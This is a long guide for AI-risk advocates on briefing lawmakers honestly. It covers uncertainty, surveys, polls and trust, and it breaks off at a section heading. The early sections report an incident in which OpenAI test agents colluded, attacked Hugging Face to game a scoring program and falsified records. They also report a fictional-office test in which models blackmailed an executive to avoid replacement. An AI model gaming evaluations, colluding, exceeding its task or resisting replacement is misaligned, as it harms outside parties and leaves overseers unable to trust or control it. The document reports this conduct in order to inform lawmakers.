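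The influence of real events on legislation is no easier to judge. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill switch bill became public on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the incident probably affected the bill's timing and publicity more than its contents.

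In May, Anthropic's executives gave the same House committee a live demonstration of Mythos finding and reasoning about software flaws (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). A company that demonstrates its own product as a warning is also advertising it. A briefer with a laptop can give a more modest demonstration, such as having an agent book an imaginary trip, and should tell lawmakers if the agent failed earlier that day.

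### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published reports on the July 2026 break-in, so a briefer doesn't need to rely on headlines. The outside report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

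OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. An agent passed an exercise by breaking into a practice program and retrieving a hidden piece of data. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, but on 8 July some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

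When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

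The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program, though many press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. Judging by their written reasoning, they worried that the scoring program would check how they had got each one. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

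The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal by means their developers never intended, that they can do it together, and that a leading company can fail to notice for days. This was a limited and temporary loss of control. The incident isn't evidence that the agents wanted power or would have resisted a determined attempt to stop them. The conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had given hacking agents impossible tasks, a lot of time and fewer safeguards than its public products have. But a company created those conditions itself, and others run similar tests. If a lawmaker asks whether this is the chatbot on their phone, the briefer should say that most of the activity came from an internal model, but roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

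A lawmaker could hear all this in about half a minute:

> "In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Nobody told them to, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. That was a real but limited loss of control. It doesn't show that they were seeking power, or that people couldn't have stopped them."

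Here is a version that a lawmaker might hear from a less careful visitor:

> "OpenAI's AI went rogue, stole the answers to its exam and covered its tracks, and its makers couldn't stop it."

The agents already had the answers. They did tamper with the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but these were small trials aimed at the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it's wrong to say that the company tried to stop it and failed. This correction makes the company look worse, which shows that the accurate version isn't always the milder one. Calling the incident "a test that went wrong" is also inaccurate, since the servers belonged to a real company.

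A briefer should mention the investigation's limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR said it had noted any omission that was important to its conclusions. The agreement did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things, or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. These agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", according to a passage quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. These limits do not make the main findings doubtful, but they mean that nobody independent has examined the whole incident.

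### A laboratory test in an invented office

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known experiment, a model managed email at a fictional firm. It could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both long superseded, did so in 96% of runs.

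People who repeat that figure tend to turn it into a fact about AI in general, as in "Threaten to switch an AI off and it will blackmail you 96% of the time." A fair version would be:

> "In a test set in a fictional office, some 2025 models chose blackmail in nearly every run without being told to. The researchers deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. So models can do this, but the test doesn't measure how often they would in a real office."

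Anthropic reported at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give artificial tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave them little and relied more on how agents behaved on hard tasks, where they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. METR wrote that before the July break-in, but its later findings about the agents' motives give little reason to revise it.

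An artificial test is still useful in a briefing because it lets researchers see a behaviour before anyone gets hurt. But a lawmaker who later learns that the office was imaginary may feel tricked, so the briefer should say in the first sentence that it was invented.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

These caveats might make a lawmaker trust the briefer less. The best evidence on this comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

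In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure from an official report, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All participants then rated their trust on seven-point scales.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
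|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust for the range could have been chance, but when the researchers combined the four online experiments, a range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. Trust in the source hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell a little with the sentence (0.21). On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Adding "estimated" before a number didn't work, because people didn't notice that it meant anything.

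A later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people also found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Older studies of health risks had more mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that across several of them, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

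The results are reassuring for a briefer describing uncertainty about something that has already happened. "METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and the true figure is probably somewhat higher" is a statement of this kind, like an unemployment figure. The experiments didn't test uncertainty about the future, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and they didn't test lawmakers. People also ought to trust a number less if it really is unreliable.

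### What people hear when a briefer says "likely"

Listeners understand words such as "likely" in very different ways, though these words feel safer than numbers because nobody can prove them wrong. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from a report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability.

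Of the 65 people who saw no definitions, only 3.1% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, and 7.7% gave one for "likely" that was entirely above 66%. Another 67 people could look up the definitions at any time and did only slightly better, at 6% and 16.4%. This was a strict test, because most of the other ranges overlapped with the official one. But people who got the ranges wrong tended to place them too close to 50%. In related research by Budescu, people's average estimate for "very likely" was 62% (Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014)).

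At the other end of the scale, about half the volunteers in both groups also gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely outside the official range of under 10%. A sceptic who tells a lawmaker that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may therefore cause more worry than intended, and a campaigner who calls it "very likely" may cause less.

Putting a number beside a term like "very likely" helps convey how certain a claim is. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. When the sentence itself included the number, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people's interpretations came closer to the intended meaning in every language.

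A briefer who thinks something is unlikely could say, "Unlikely, by which I mean about one in twenty." A probability for AI risk needs more explanation than one for rainfall, because it isn't calculated from data. "Between 5% and 20%" sounds like a range for the unemployment rate, which statisticians calculate from a sample, but for AI catastrophe it may only mean that one person said 5% and another said 20%. The briefer should say whose estimate it is, what event it refers to and by what date.

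### Informing and persuading

In 2020, Michael Blastland and colleagues, several of them from Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, published five rules for presenting evidence. The Communication Initiative's *Five Rules for Evidence Communication* summarises them with the pandemic in mind, and they carry over to AI fairly well:

1. **Inform, not persuade.** Help people understand the evidence and decide for themselves.
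2. **Offer balance, not false balance.** Experts disagree about extinction, so a lawmaker should hear both views. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that needs no opposing speaker.
3. **Disclose uncertainties.** Say what nobody knows, such as whether more capable agents would escape for good.
4. **State the quality of the evidence.** "Three investigators had six days" tells a lawmaker more than "an independent study found".
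5. **Inoculate against misinformation.** Warn people about a false claim before they meet it, as with the story about stolen answers.

The first rule is awkward for anyone who wants something from lawmakers. The guidance allows for this by treating aims as a range from informing to open persuasion, within which communicators should decide where they stand. An advocate could fairly reply that lawmakers expect to be lobbied, and that somebody who believes a disaster is coming shouldn't describe it neutrally. That reply is weakest in a private meeting, where nobody else will supply what the advocate leaves out.

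A workable compromise is to keep the evidence separate from the request. The briefer describes the evidence in terms an informed opponent would accept, then says something like, "That's what we know. Now I'll tell you what I think you should do about it." Advocates also need to apply the fifth rule carefully. Warning a lawmaker about a false story is helpful, but warning them that anyone who doubts extinction risk is paid by the industry would only protect the advocate from criticism.

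The guidance also includes a checklist from John Krebs, the first chairman of the UK's Food Standards Agency, for talking to the public in a crisis. The communicator says what they know, what they don't know, what they are doing to find out and what people can do meanwhile, and warns that the advice will change. Briefers on AI often leave out that warning, though the best model available in spring may be out of date by autumn.

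### Surveys and personal estimates

The figure lawmakers are most likely to meet comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The median is the middle answer, and the mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Both figures are accurate, but an advocate can make the survey sound three times as alarming by choosing the mean. It's better to give both, and to mention that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

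Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey because many of the questions seemed to him to be written from an "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would be too high, though some people who found the subject silly might also have taken part to answer zero. Results can depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk, asked a very similar question beforehand, gave a mean of 50.5%. People who attend such an event aren't typical, though AI had also advanced since 2023.

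Newer work uses narrower questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the latest round of a continuing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The panel of forecasters includes AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions). A lawmaker can at least tell what such a forecast is about, which isn't true of a forecast of "doom".

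Experts have no track record on AI catastrophe, and their record on AI progress is short. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)). OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. This shows that the speed of AI progress can surprise informed people, though one result can't prove a 30% forecast wrong. Knowing the field may not help much with prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

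Individual experts' estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Paul Christiano at 46%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Dario Amodei at 10–25%, and others close to zero. It also warns that many of these people gave no date and meant different things by "doom". In a 2023 post, Christiano gave 46% as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. Quoting the 46% as his forecast of extinction would therefore more than double his estimate.

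People use these numbers to express how worried they are, and the numbers aren't measurements. A meteorologist who forecasts a 20% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a fifth of such days, but nobody can count how often civilisations survive superintelligence. It's still reasonable for a lawmaker to take notice when someone who helped invent the technology says 10–20%. An average of the estimates would mean very little, even though it would look scientific.

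Sorting experts into the worried and the unworried also leaves out some important positions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A lawmaker persuaded by them wouldn't ban superintelligence, but might well fund resilience, for example by spending money on hospital computers.

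In October 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' *misalignment* (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. An industry lobbyist could quote only the best guess, and a campaigner only the doubts. A lawmaker needs to hear both, because a risk that is low mainly due to limited capabilities may rise as models improve.

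### What polls can support

Polls can show a member of Congress whether acting on AI would be popular, but not whether AI is dangerous, because the respondents have no special knowledge of that. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A briefer can fairly tell a nervous Republican that most Republicans share the concern. It would be a stretch to say that 64% want a pause, because people who think AI is developing too fast may not favor that way of slowing it down.

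Small changes in the wording of a poll question can change the answers a lot. In a comparison that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them, although the two policies are the same. Anyone quoting a poll about "banning" AI should remember that different wording might have changed the result.

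Poll results on extinction vary at least as much. In the June poll of registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, which suggests a fairly calm public. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the gap may come from events that summer, and the two polls sampled different groups. But much of it probably comes from the questions, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire.

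When several differently worded polls point the same way, the direction is safer to quote than any single percentage. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. When citing a single poll, the briefer should read out the question, say who paid for the poll and leave the full results with the staffer.

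### A two-minute statement

An advocate visiting an MP could put the evidence together like this. It takes about two minutes to say:

> "In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. Nobody told them to, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. Outside investigators read the agents' records, so I'm confident about what happened. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover why training produced agents like that, or whether they'd have done anything worse. So a company can lose control of its agents for days. We can't tell from this whether more capable agents could escape for good, and experts disagree about it. Some leading researchers think AI could kill everyone, others think that's very unlikely, and others expect big changes but think we'll have time to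 adapt if we start strengthening our institutions now. Any percentages you hear are personal judgements that nobody can check yet. In October, a group called METR reviewed the risk from the models of another AI company, Anthropic. Its best guess was that the risk of those models causing a catastrophe on their own was low as of July, but it thought that was mainly because they weren't capable enough, and less because the safeguards were good. Models are improving quickly, so I wouldn't count on the risk staying low. That's the evidence as I understand it. I work for a campaign that wants stricter rules, so please check it with someone who doesn't. I'd like you to ask the technology secretary how soon the government would find out if something like July's attack happened here."

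The statement leaves out the polls because they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is, and leaves out the blackmail test because explaining the invented office would take another 20 seconds. The briefer can mention the polls or the test if the MP asks how voters feel or whether models ever deceive people. It's worth first reading a statement like this to someone who thinks the risk is small. They may well object to the request, but if they object to the description of the evidence, that description needs rewriting.

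## Earning trust, and how it is lost

An advocate who asks an MP to check the evidence with somebody else is admitting that their own word may not be enough, because they want something from the meeting. The MP may never find time to check, so they need some other reason to believe what they hear.

### What a lawmaker has to believe

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not you can monitor that person. An MP who repeats an advocate's figure in the Commons is vulnerable in this sense, because the MP will look foolish if the figure is wrong. Cooperation requires much less. A lawmaker can put a written question for an advocate they don't trust at all, since so little can go wrong, so a small favour isn't necessarily a sign of trust.

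Some people trust more readily than others. Mayer and colleagues argue that trust also depends on how much ability, benevolence and integrity a person sees in the other party.

| | What the lawmaker has to believe | Conduct that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The visitor knows this subject | Explaining what each clause of a draft would do without looking it up |
| Benevolence | The visitor wishes the office well, apart from what they hope to get | Answering "silly questions" patiently, including ones that have nothing to do with the request |
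| Integrity | The visitor keeps to principles the lawmaker accepts | Admitting where their expertise ends, and telling every party the same thing |

Ability is specific to a subject, so a lawmaker may reasonably trust a researcher on how models fail and ignore the same person's views on getting a bill through the Lords.

Benevolence is the hardest part of trustworthiness for an advocate to show. Mayer and colleagues illustrate it with a mentor who gets no reward for helping, whereas an advocate may be patient only to win signatures. Helping when there is no signature to win is better evidence of benevolence, such as explaining data centres to a staffer whose boss has already refused to sign.

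Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start, because people can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as the two sides get to know each other. So at a first meeting, a staffer's earlier call to a colleague who has already met the visitors may matter more than the visitors' warmth.

*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested the model in a 14-month workplace study. Employees' trust in top management rose after their employer introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and the three qualities accounted for the link between the system and trust. But lawmakers may have only half an hour to judge an advocate, rather than the months that employees have to judge their managers.

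### Competence and confidence

The parliamentarians and staffers who met ControlAI valued the chance to ask silly questions. Several, especially MPs and their staffers, also told García Martínez that tech firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from an organisation concerned with the risks.

García Martínez thinks MPs should want to work with someone competent, and distinguishes competence from sounding sure. Competent people say when a question is outside their field, make clear how certain they are of each claim, and know the details they ought to know. García Martínez considers confidence "cheap and often suspect" in Parliament, where somebody is always trying to influence somebody else.

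Experiments on advice partly support this. In 11 studies published in 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. A briefer can therefore sound confident while describing something uncertain, as in "I'd put it at about one in five, and here's why." The results also fit the finding that giving a numerical range reduces trust in a source very little.

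Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After a mistake, the less confident witness could even seem more believable than the confident one. Neither set of experiments used lawmakers as subjects, but a staffer who checks claims after a meeting is well placed to find mistakes.

### When talk is cheap

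Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to send and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender talking to a receiver whose decision affects them both. It shows that if their interests differ, the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the true value, not the value itself.

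Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and an advocate knows the level but a lawmaker doesn't. The lawmaker wants rules exactly as strong as the danger, and the advocate wants them 10 points stronger. If the lawmaker believed any exact figure the advocate gave, the advocate would say 50 when the danger was 40. The lawmaker could learn to subtract 10, but then the advocate would say 60, and so on.

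They can still communicate if both take "low" to mean below 30 and "high" to mean anything above it. The lawmaker then chooses rules of strength 15 on hearing "low" and 65 on hearing "high", the middle of each band. An advocate who knows the danger is 20 wants rules of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the advocate does best by truthfully saying "low". If the danger is exactly 30, the advocate wants 40, which is equally far from both. But if the advocate wanted rules 25 points stronger than the lawmaker did, even this crude code would stop working, and the lawmaker would learn nothing.

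MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that, at the extremes, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, and nothing useful if one side's gain is the other's loss. When an advocate who wants a ban says "this is very dangerous", a lawmaker who wants light rules has good reason to give the warning little weight, because their goals are so different. The lawmaker can learn more from the same warning if the advocate has sometimes said that a new model was nothing to worry about.

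Other economic models assume that listeners can verify what they hear, so a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these models and cheap talk as two extremes. Briefings contain some of each, because a staffer can look up what a minister said but can't look up when superintelligence will arrive. When claims can be checked, listeners can also learn from what a speaker withholds. A staffer who asks for a poll's full results and never gets them can guess that they weaken the speaker's case.

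Concern for their reputation also keeps people honest. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, note that lying can ruin lobbyists on Capitol Hill and that even milder evasions can lose them access. This works best on people who expect to come back. A volunteer making a single visit has less to lose, and someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe within three years may see little point in protecting their reputation for the next ten.

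### Lobbying as free help

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is usually a way to help allies rather than change minds. In their account, lawmakers care about more issues than they have time for, so a lobbyist gives an ally research, political intelligence and labour, and the ally can then do more about a goal they share. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which looks wasteful if the aim is persuasion.

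"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" compares an advocate's help to a matching grant, because the lawmaker's office has to contribute something as well. If an advocate offers a good amendment, the lawmaker may tell an assistant to drop other work and help with it, so another issue gets less attention. The theory also explains why groups with no money for election campaigns still get meetings, since they can offer research and a reputation for accuracy.

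ControlAI's work with Alex Sobel on the kill switch amendment is a good example of this kind of help. Its policy of contacting every lawmaker doesn't fit Hall and Deardorff's prediction that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted lawmakers. But they accept that persuasion sometimes makes sense, and a campaign on a subject most lawmakers have never considered has few allies to help at first.

Their theory also means that an office's friendliness is weak evidence that an advocate is honest. The lawmaker may trust the advocate because they want the same thing, and an office that wants a claim to be true has less reason to check it. Advocates should therefore be especially careful with the information they give their allies.

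### How much an admission should count

Suppose a lawmaker has met 100 AI advocates and thinks half of them are candid and the other half are persuaders, who will say whatever works. The lawmaker asks each advocate for the best argument against their own proposal. Candid advocates concede a weak point in their case 80% of the time, and persuaders 20%.

Of the 50 candid advocates, 40 concede something, and so do 10 of the 50 persuaders. An advocate who concedes a point is therefore candid in 40 cases out of 50, so the lawmaker's estimate should rise from 50% to 80%. If an advocate concedes nothing, it should fall to 20%. This is *Bayes' rule*, which is easiest to use with odds:

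new odds = old odds × (chance of a concession from a candid advocate ÷ chance of one from a persuader)

The starting odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 4, so one concession makes the odds 4 to 1. A second, independent concession makes them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The second must be independent because two concessions from the same rehearsed speech are only one piece of evidence.

The calculation fails once persuaders learn to concede weak points. If they do so 60% of the time, one concession raises the estimate only to about 57%. If they do so 80% of the time, the lawmaker learns nothing from a concession. Persuaders can easily learn from any guide to lobbying that admitting a weakness makes them look honest. They will prefer concessions that don't hurt their case, such as "of course, nobody can predict the future". Admitting that "this clause wouldn't have stopped the attack on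 Hugging Face" hurts an advocate's case much more.

Answers that staff can check are harder to fake. Suppose a staffer asks an unexpected factual question and later looks up the answer. If 90% of candid advocates would answer accurately or admit they didn't know, but only 30% of persuaders would, one such answer raises the estimated chance that an advocate is candid from 50% to 75%. Persuaders can improve on 30% only by learning the facts and reporting them correctly, which is what the lawmaker wanted. Persuaders can still choose which facts to volunteer, so it's better for the staffer to choose the question.

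### What happened when lobbyists briefed legislators

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether it matters who delivers the information. In the lower house of a southern US state, they randomly assigned legislators to hear about bills on veterans from a citizen advocate, from a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, or from neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature. Both messengers gave the same policy information face to face.

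| | Share of bills cosponsored | Estimated effect after adjustment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 16.3% | – | – |
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points | 2.1 |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points | 3.1 |

The raw gap overstates the staffer's effect because the staffer happened to be assigned two popular bills more often. The adjusted estimate of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information worked when it came from the staffer. This experiment alone can't establish that, although Zelizer's earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points. In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent research to legislators in a northern state and asked for supportive tweets, but the research made no detectable difference.

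These results suggest that good information may not be enough to persuade legislators. They fit the idea that legislators discount what they hear from people who want something. But the bills in the experiments were already drafted, and research might have more influence earlier. The experiments also measured support, not trust or understanding.

The setting of a meeting may matter more than the information presented there. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* describes an experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues in California's legislature. A lobbying firm invited a randomly chosen third of legislators to meet in a restaurant and another third to meet in their offices, and did not invite the rest. It made the same request to every lawmaker or staffer it met, which was to support a policy in a social media post. The rate of public support was more than 25 percentage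 points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding a 12-point effect. Not everyone accepted the invitation, so the larger figure may count only those who met the lobbyist. One of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm.

Restaurant meetings had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the lobbyist's, so they seem better at getting sympathisers to act than at winning over opponents. The experiment provided no evidence that the meetings improved anyone's understanding of the policy. Congress's ethics rules bar members from accepting most meals from registered lobbyists.

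Accepting a coffee is a simpler way to be sociable. García Martínez once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was already late, and was dismayed when a colleague accepted. The colleague explained afterwards that visitors who make time only for their talking points look like salespeople who will leave once they have what they want.

No comparable experiment has tested whether patient answers make lawmakers trust a visitor. The favourable reports come from campaigners, who have an interest in their method working and whose hosts were too polite to complain. Lawmakers who enjoyed asking silly questions may also have been more sympathetic from the start. Patient answers are still worth the time because they help people understand, whether or not they build trust.

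### Admitting a conflict of interest

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied honest advisers who have to reveal that they could profit from their advice. In six experiments with 1,766 people, they found a *disclosure penalty*: disclosure made people think worse of the adviser's character, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. The penalty shrank if people heard that the conflict came from something beyond the adviser's control, such as how an employer pays its staff. Most advocates can't honestly use that excuse, because they chose to work for a cause.

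Disclosure can also increase trust when it shows that the advice goes against the adviser's interest. Sah and Feiler give the example of an emergency doctor who refused to order a needless scan for a teenage girl and told her father that the scan would have earned extra money. Jacob Coxon sent a similar signal by giving up a stake in Anthropic before warning about AI. Sah and Feiler found that the overall effect depends on whether this signal is stronger than the penalty for disclosing.

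Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when an adviser who disclosed an interest added that the law required the disclosure. They suggest that people otherwise take disclosure as a sign of honesty, which defeats its purpose. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, mistrust was as common with disclosure as without it. Sah and Feiler cite earlier research in which people felt pressure to follow advice they didn't trust, so a briefer who has just disclosed an interest shouldn't press lawmakers for a decision during the briefing.

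Advocates can't count on disclosure to win trust, and may lose a little trust by it. They should disclose anyway, because lawmakers need the information to judge the advice.

### Industry's access and money

The AI industry meets ministers far more often than its critics do. Two members of Torchbearer Community, one of whom posts as lgonza, went through the UK government's published records from October 2024 to December 2025. They counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings held by the industry and organisations that favour AI. Of these, 314 (about five a week) were with ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

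The count leaves out meetings with special advisers and informal conversations, so the real total is probably higher. The authors give the ratio as 8.7 to 1, but 314 to 28 is about 11 to 1. Some meetings may belong to neither group. The authors also decided what counted as AI-related, and they have a declared interest. Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff helped found it, and ControlAI was able to comment on a draft.

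The figures cover only ministers. MPs don't have to publish their meetings, so nobody can say how often companies brief backbenchers, the MPs ControlAI mostly targets. The authors acknowledge that ministers are supposed to meet companies and that a meeting doesn't prove undue influence, but the count does show whose account of AI a minister is most likely to have heard that week.

In the US, companies can also spend money on elections. García Martínez cites a New York Times report that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two *super PACs* before the 2026 midterms. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. García Martínez also quotes Mass_Driver's count of federal lobbyists in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Google's parent company Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta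 lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the total of 299 isn't a count of AI lobbyists.

Some industry money goes toward supporting regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. An advocate who tells a lawmaker that all industry money goes toward opposing regulation is wrong, and the lawmaker may know it.

### What critics say about AI safety advocates

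Safety advocates have rich backers too. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics objected that the fellowship put people from a network preoccupied with human extinction close to policymakers, and that the resulting rules might favor the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

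Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says that fellows take direction from their host offices. Defenders of such programmes add that Congress would have even less expertise without them, and that members can ignore a fellow's advice. These are fair replies, but Camp and colleagues' results, though weak, suggest that lawmakers may listen more to an insider than to a visitor. The more an office trusts an adviser, the more it needs to know who pays their salary. The objection would apply equally to fellows funded by a chip company.

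Critics also complain that advocates frighten people, sometimes for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means getting rules written to suit yourself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California safety law the company had supported exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the charge of crushing start-ups, but a company that already does what the law requires could still gain other advantages from it.

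Campaign groups have no product to sell, but they raise money, and a frightening message may raise more. Advocates accused of alarmism reply that a warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look mistaken even when it was reasonable, just as most people who buy fire insurance never have a fire. But someone who was simply wrong could say the same. Advocates can answer the accusation better by giving a lawmaker's office a few written predictions for the next six months, including some about things they expect not to happen, and coming back to go through them.

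### How advocates lose trust

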